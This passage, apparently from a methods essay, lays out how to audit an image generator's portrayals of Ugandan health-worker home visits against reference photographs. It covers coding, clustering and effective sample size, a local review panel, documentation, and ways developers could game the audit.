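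The foundation already had pictures that focused on the need for services and wanted ones that showed "what empowerment looks like". Photographs taken for that purpose may show families playing a larger part in a visit than they usually do. A generator compared with these photographs would then look more biased towards the health worker than it is.

The researcher lists every Ugandan home visit in the collection and draws 200 at random. There may well be fewer than 200, since the original pictures covered three countries and many activities. In that case, adding home visits from another library or accepting a smaller sample would be better than filling the gap with clinic scenes.

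For each photograph, the researcher records who took it, who paid, what the brief asked for, what directions the photographer gave and who chose the picture. The photographer's identity can change the encounter. A Black woman photographer from the Global North told Alenichev and colleagues that people were surprised to see her behind the camera, asked her about herself and seemed to feel safer. The date can also matter. Another photographer said teams visit rural East African hospitals on the day the healthy baby club meets, which gives the impression that the visiting organisation provides the care.

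The Library of Congress' *Farm Security Administration/Office of War Information Black-and-White Negatives* is one of the few collections that keep what the editors rejected. It holds about 175,000 pictures of American life that a government unit produced or acquired between 1935 and 1944. The unit's photographers often worked from a shooting script. In the early years the unit's head, Roy Stryker, made nearly all the decisions about which frames to print. He classed the rest as "killed", and staff sometimes punched a hole through the negative. Anyone can now view both the killed and the printed frames online.

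These photographs are too old, and from the wrong country, to serve as a reference for Uganda today. But a researcher could use them to test how much selection matters, by checking whether the person in charge dominates a larger share of the printed frames than of the killed ones. This test would miss part of the editors' influence, because most killed frames are near-duplicates of printed ones, and because the script discouraged the photographer from taking some pictures, which can't be coded if they were never taken.

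### What the coders record

Two coders independently look at all 1,200 pictures, in random order and without captions. At two minutes a picture, this takes each coder 40 hours. They first record whether each picture shows a health worker and at least one family member in a home. Some generated images will fail this test, as some of Tang and colleagues' emergency pictures did. The researcher should report these failures rather than replace the images, but to keep the arithmetic simple, the invented results assume that every image passed.

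| Question | How coders answer | What the answer can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking? | Health worker, family member, several people, nobody or unclear | What they are saying, or who spoke a moment earlier |
| Who touches whom? | Each pair, and whether the touch looks medical, affectionate or practical | Whether the person wanted to be touched |
| Who looks at the camera? | Each person separately | Whether a photographer asked them to |
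| Who is passive? | Anyone with no task, gesture or speech, with a separate code for people facing the speaker | Whether they chose to stay quiet |
| Does the health worker dominate the frame? | Yes, if nobody else is as large in the picture and nobody's head is higher | Whether the family would feel dominated |

If agreement on a question falls below a kappa of 0.70, the coders clarify the definition and code that question again. Body direction will probably be easier to code than posture, because Tang and colleagues' AI judges matched human coders 91.8% of the time on which way a bystander faced, a much higher rate than for posture.

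### What 1,000 images are worth

Suppose the health worker dominates the frame in 620 of the 1,000 generated images (62%) and in 82 of the 200 photographs (41%). The gap is 21 percentage points.

The margin of error depends on how much the images resemble one another. Fifty images from one prompt show the same kind of visit, so they are more alike than images from different prompts, and each new one adds less information. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview many households in one village. In *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a chapter of a United Nations handbook, Kalton, Brick and Lê explain how to calculate the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision:

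$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (b-1)\rho} = \frac{1000}{1 + 49 \times 0.1} = \frac{1000}{5.9} \approx 169$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, $b$ the number from each prompt, and $\rho$ the correlation between images from the same prompt. A correlation of 0.1 would mean that the rate for a single prompt typically differs from 62% by about 15 points. For example, the health worker might dominate 77% of the pictures of vaccination visits and 47% of those about diet.

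The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. For household surveys, Kalton and colleagues give values near zero for age and sex and often 0.03 to 0.05 for other variables, but much higher values for questions such as access to a village clinic. The researcher should estimate the correlation from the images.

With 169 effective images and 200 photographs, the 95% margin of error on the gap is:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{169} + \frac{0.41 \times 0.59}{200}} \approx 0.10$$

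So the gap is 21 points, give or take about 10. If the researcher treated all 1,000 images as independent, the margin would be about 7 points, which is too narrow. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found the same kind of mistake in tests of language models. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for that grouping tripled the standard error, but on another it made almost no difference, so researchers can't apply a fixed correction.

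Making more images from the same 20 prompts would hardly help, because the choice of prompts would still be a source of uncertainty.

| Prompts | Images per prompt | Total images | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 250 | 1,000 | 39 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 169 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 196 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 526 |

A hundred prompts with ten images each would therefore be a better design for estimating the overall gap. Making 50 images per prompt is useful for seeing how individual prompts behave, though the margin of error for each prompt is still about 14 percentage points. *Semantic Approach to Quantifying the Consistency of Diffusion Model Image Generation* (2024) found that 20 images per prompt were enough for a stable score, but that score measured how alike the images were, not how often something appeared in them.

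Whether to make this correction depends on what the prompts stand for. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the decision should follow from how researchers drew the sample or assigned the treatment. The 10-point margin is right if the 20 prompts stand for all the briefs an editor might write, but the 7-point margin is about right if a charity plans to use only these 20.

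### When one photographer took 80 of the pictures

Photographs by the same person may also resemble one another, because photographers have habits about where to stand and whom to focus on. This is a concern with Images of Empowerment because the credited examples from all three countries in the Hewlett Foundation's announcement are by one photographer, Jonathan Torgovnik.

Suppose ten photographers took 20 of the 200 pictures each, again with a correlation of 0.1. The photographs are then worth about 69 independent ones. If one photographer took 80, another 30, another 20 and the other seven took 10 each, the loss is greater. Kalton and colleagues give a formula for uneven groups, which replaces the average group size with one that gives large groups more weight:

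$$b' = \frac{\sum b_i^2}{\sum b_i} = \frac{80^2 + 30^2 + 20^2 + 7 \times 10^2}{200} = 42$$

| Assumption about the photographs | Effective sample size | Gap between generated images and photographs |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 200 | 21 points, give or take 10 |
| Ten photographers, 20 pictures each | 69 | 21 points, give or take 14 |
| Ten photographers, one of whom took 80 | 39 | 21 points, give or take 17 |

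Even the widest of these margins may be too narrow, because the usual formula assumes a large sample and there are only ten photographers. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model for small samples of grouped questions. A simpler method is to average each group before testing. *Please Reach Out* (2026), which tested how language models respond to people who disclose mental health problems, reduced its data to one average for each of 42 symptoms. Here the researcher would compare 20 prompt averages with ten photographer averages. This avoids guessing the correlation, but it counts every photographer equally, however many pictures they took.

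None of these margins accounts for flaws in the reference photographs. If the photographs' figure fell from 52% to 41% because the foundation wanted empowering pictures, about half of the gap between the photographs and the generated images comes from the commission, not the generator. The room also limits where a photographer can stand, which affects who looks largest, while a generator can place the viewpoint anywhere.

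### What the panel adds

A panel of people from around Mbale, including health workers and families they have visited, then judges 100 of the pictures. The researcher picks 60 that the coders marked as dominated by the health worker, half generated and half photographs, and 40 that the coders didn't mark that way. The panel members don't see the codes. Qadri and colleagues selected 15 people in each country for their workshops, but only 11 took part in Sri Lanka and 11 in Pakistan, so the researcher should invite more people than the panel needs.

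The members answer alone first and then discuss the pictures together. They say whether the visit could happen as shown, who seems to be in charge and how the health worker is treating the family. The form should also let them mark a picture as wrong without giving a reason. Some participants in Qadri's workshops could only say "there's a vibe" when they tried to explain what was wrong, and a checklist alone would miss those judgments.

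The panel can explain what a pose means locally, but its members may have seen too few visits to say how common it is.

### When the count and the panel disagree

Suppose the panel says that in 12 of the 30 generated images, and 12 of the 30 photographs, the health worker is standing only because the family has not yet offered a seat, which the panel considers good manners. If the same proportion held for all the pictures coded as dominated, the share coded that way would fall from 62% to 37% for generated images and from 41% to 25% for photographs, and the gap would shrink to about 13 points. But 30 pictures of each kind are too few to rely on. Including the uncertainty in the panel's judgments, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the gap could be zero.

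The researcher should add a code for a visitor waiting to sit down and have the coders go through all 1,200 pictures again, which would give a more precise answer than the panel's 60. This is better than replacing the count with the panel's estimate or ignoring the panel. The 62% and 41% are still correct as counts of a pose, but it would be a mistake to call that pose disrespectful.

Other disagreements need different responses. If the panel notices that the coders mistook a visiting aunt for the health worker, the researcher corrects the error. If the panel is divided, the researcher reports how many people took each side. If the panel objects to something the codebook doesn't cover, such as the way a generated mother holds her baby, the researcher reports the objection and adds a question about it to the next audit. These rules are best written down before anyone sees the results, because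 researchers can be tempted to trust whichever method gives the answer they expected.

### The record attached to each picture

For each generated image, the auditors keep a file recording the generator's version, the date, the prompt, any rewritten prompt, the seed and the settings. If a service doesn't let users set the seed, they note that in the file. These records let someone else repeat the test or check the totals, but they don't show whose photographs the developer used for training.

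The researcher records how each photograph was made and what the people in it agreed to. The foundation's releases make the collection unusually well documented. The researcher should still check whether the releases cover coding by strangers, and remove names from the captions before the coders or an AI judge see the pictures. A caption that links a named woman to a family planning visit contains private information about her health, even if she agreed to its publication.

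Cardoso Pinto and colleagues warn against using their recommendations on ethical pictures as a checklist. This record shouldn't be used as one either, since someone could fill in every field for a photograph that the family now regrets.

### How someone could game the audit

A developer could choose seeds that give good results. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) compared five seeds on tasks such as drawing the right number of apples, and found differences too large to be due to chance. Some seeds might likewise tend to seat the health worker among the family. The auditor should therefore draw the seeds at random after fixing the prompts, and publish the seeds. A developer who knew the prompts could also train the generator on them, so the auditor should keep the prompts private until the test is over and write new ones for each test.

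A deliberately weak design is harder to spot. A developer could use four prompts with 250 images each and compare them with the set in which one photographer took 80 of the 200 pictures. There would still be 1,000 images and 200 photographs, but the margin of error would rise to about 22 points. The developer could then truthfully report that a 21-point gap was not statistically significant. A critic could instead ignore the grouping by prompt and photographer and present an 8-point gap as proof of bias. Readers can catch both if the audit publishes the number of prompts and photographers as well as the number of pictures.

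A developer could also skew the audit by trying several photo archives and reporting the one that the generator matched best. The auditor should therefore name the archive and draw the sample before making any images. For the same reason, a local organisation should recruit the panel, and the developer should have no say in who joins.

Developers could also pass the audit by tuning a generator to the codebook. If auditors always reward a seated health worker and a mother who is speaking, developers may produce that arrangement every time, much as charities produced pictures of confident women gazing upwards. The share of dominated frames would fall, but the pictures of families near Mbale would all show the same scene. Coders could detect this by measuring how much the pictures vary, though the panel might notice it sooner.
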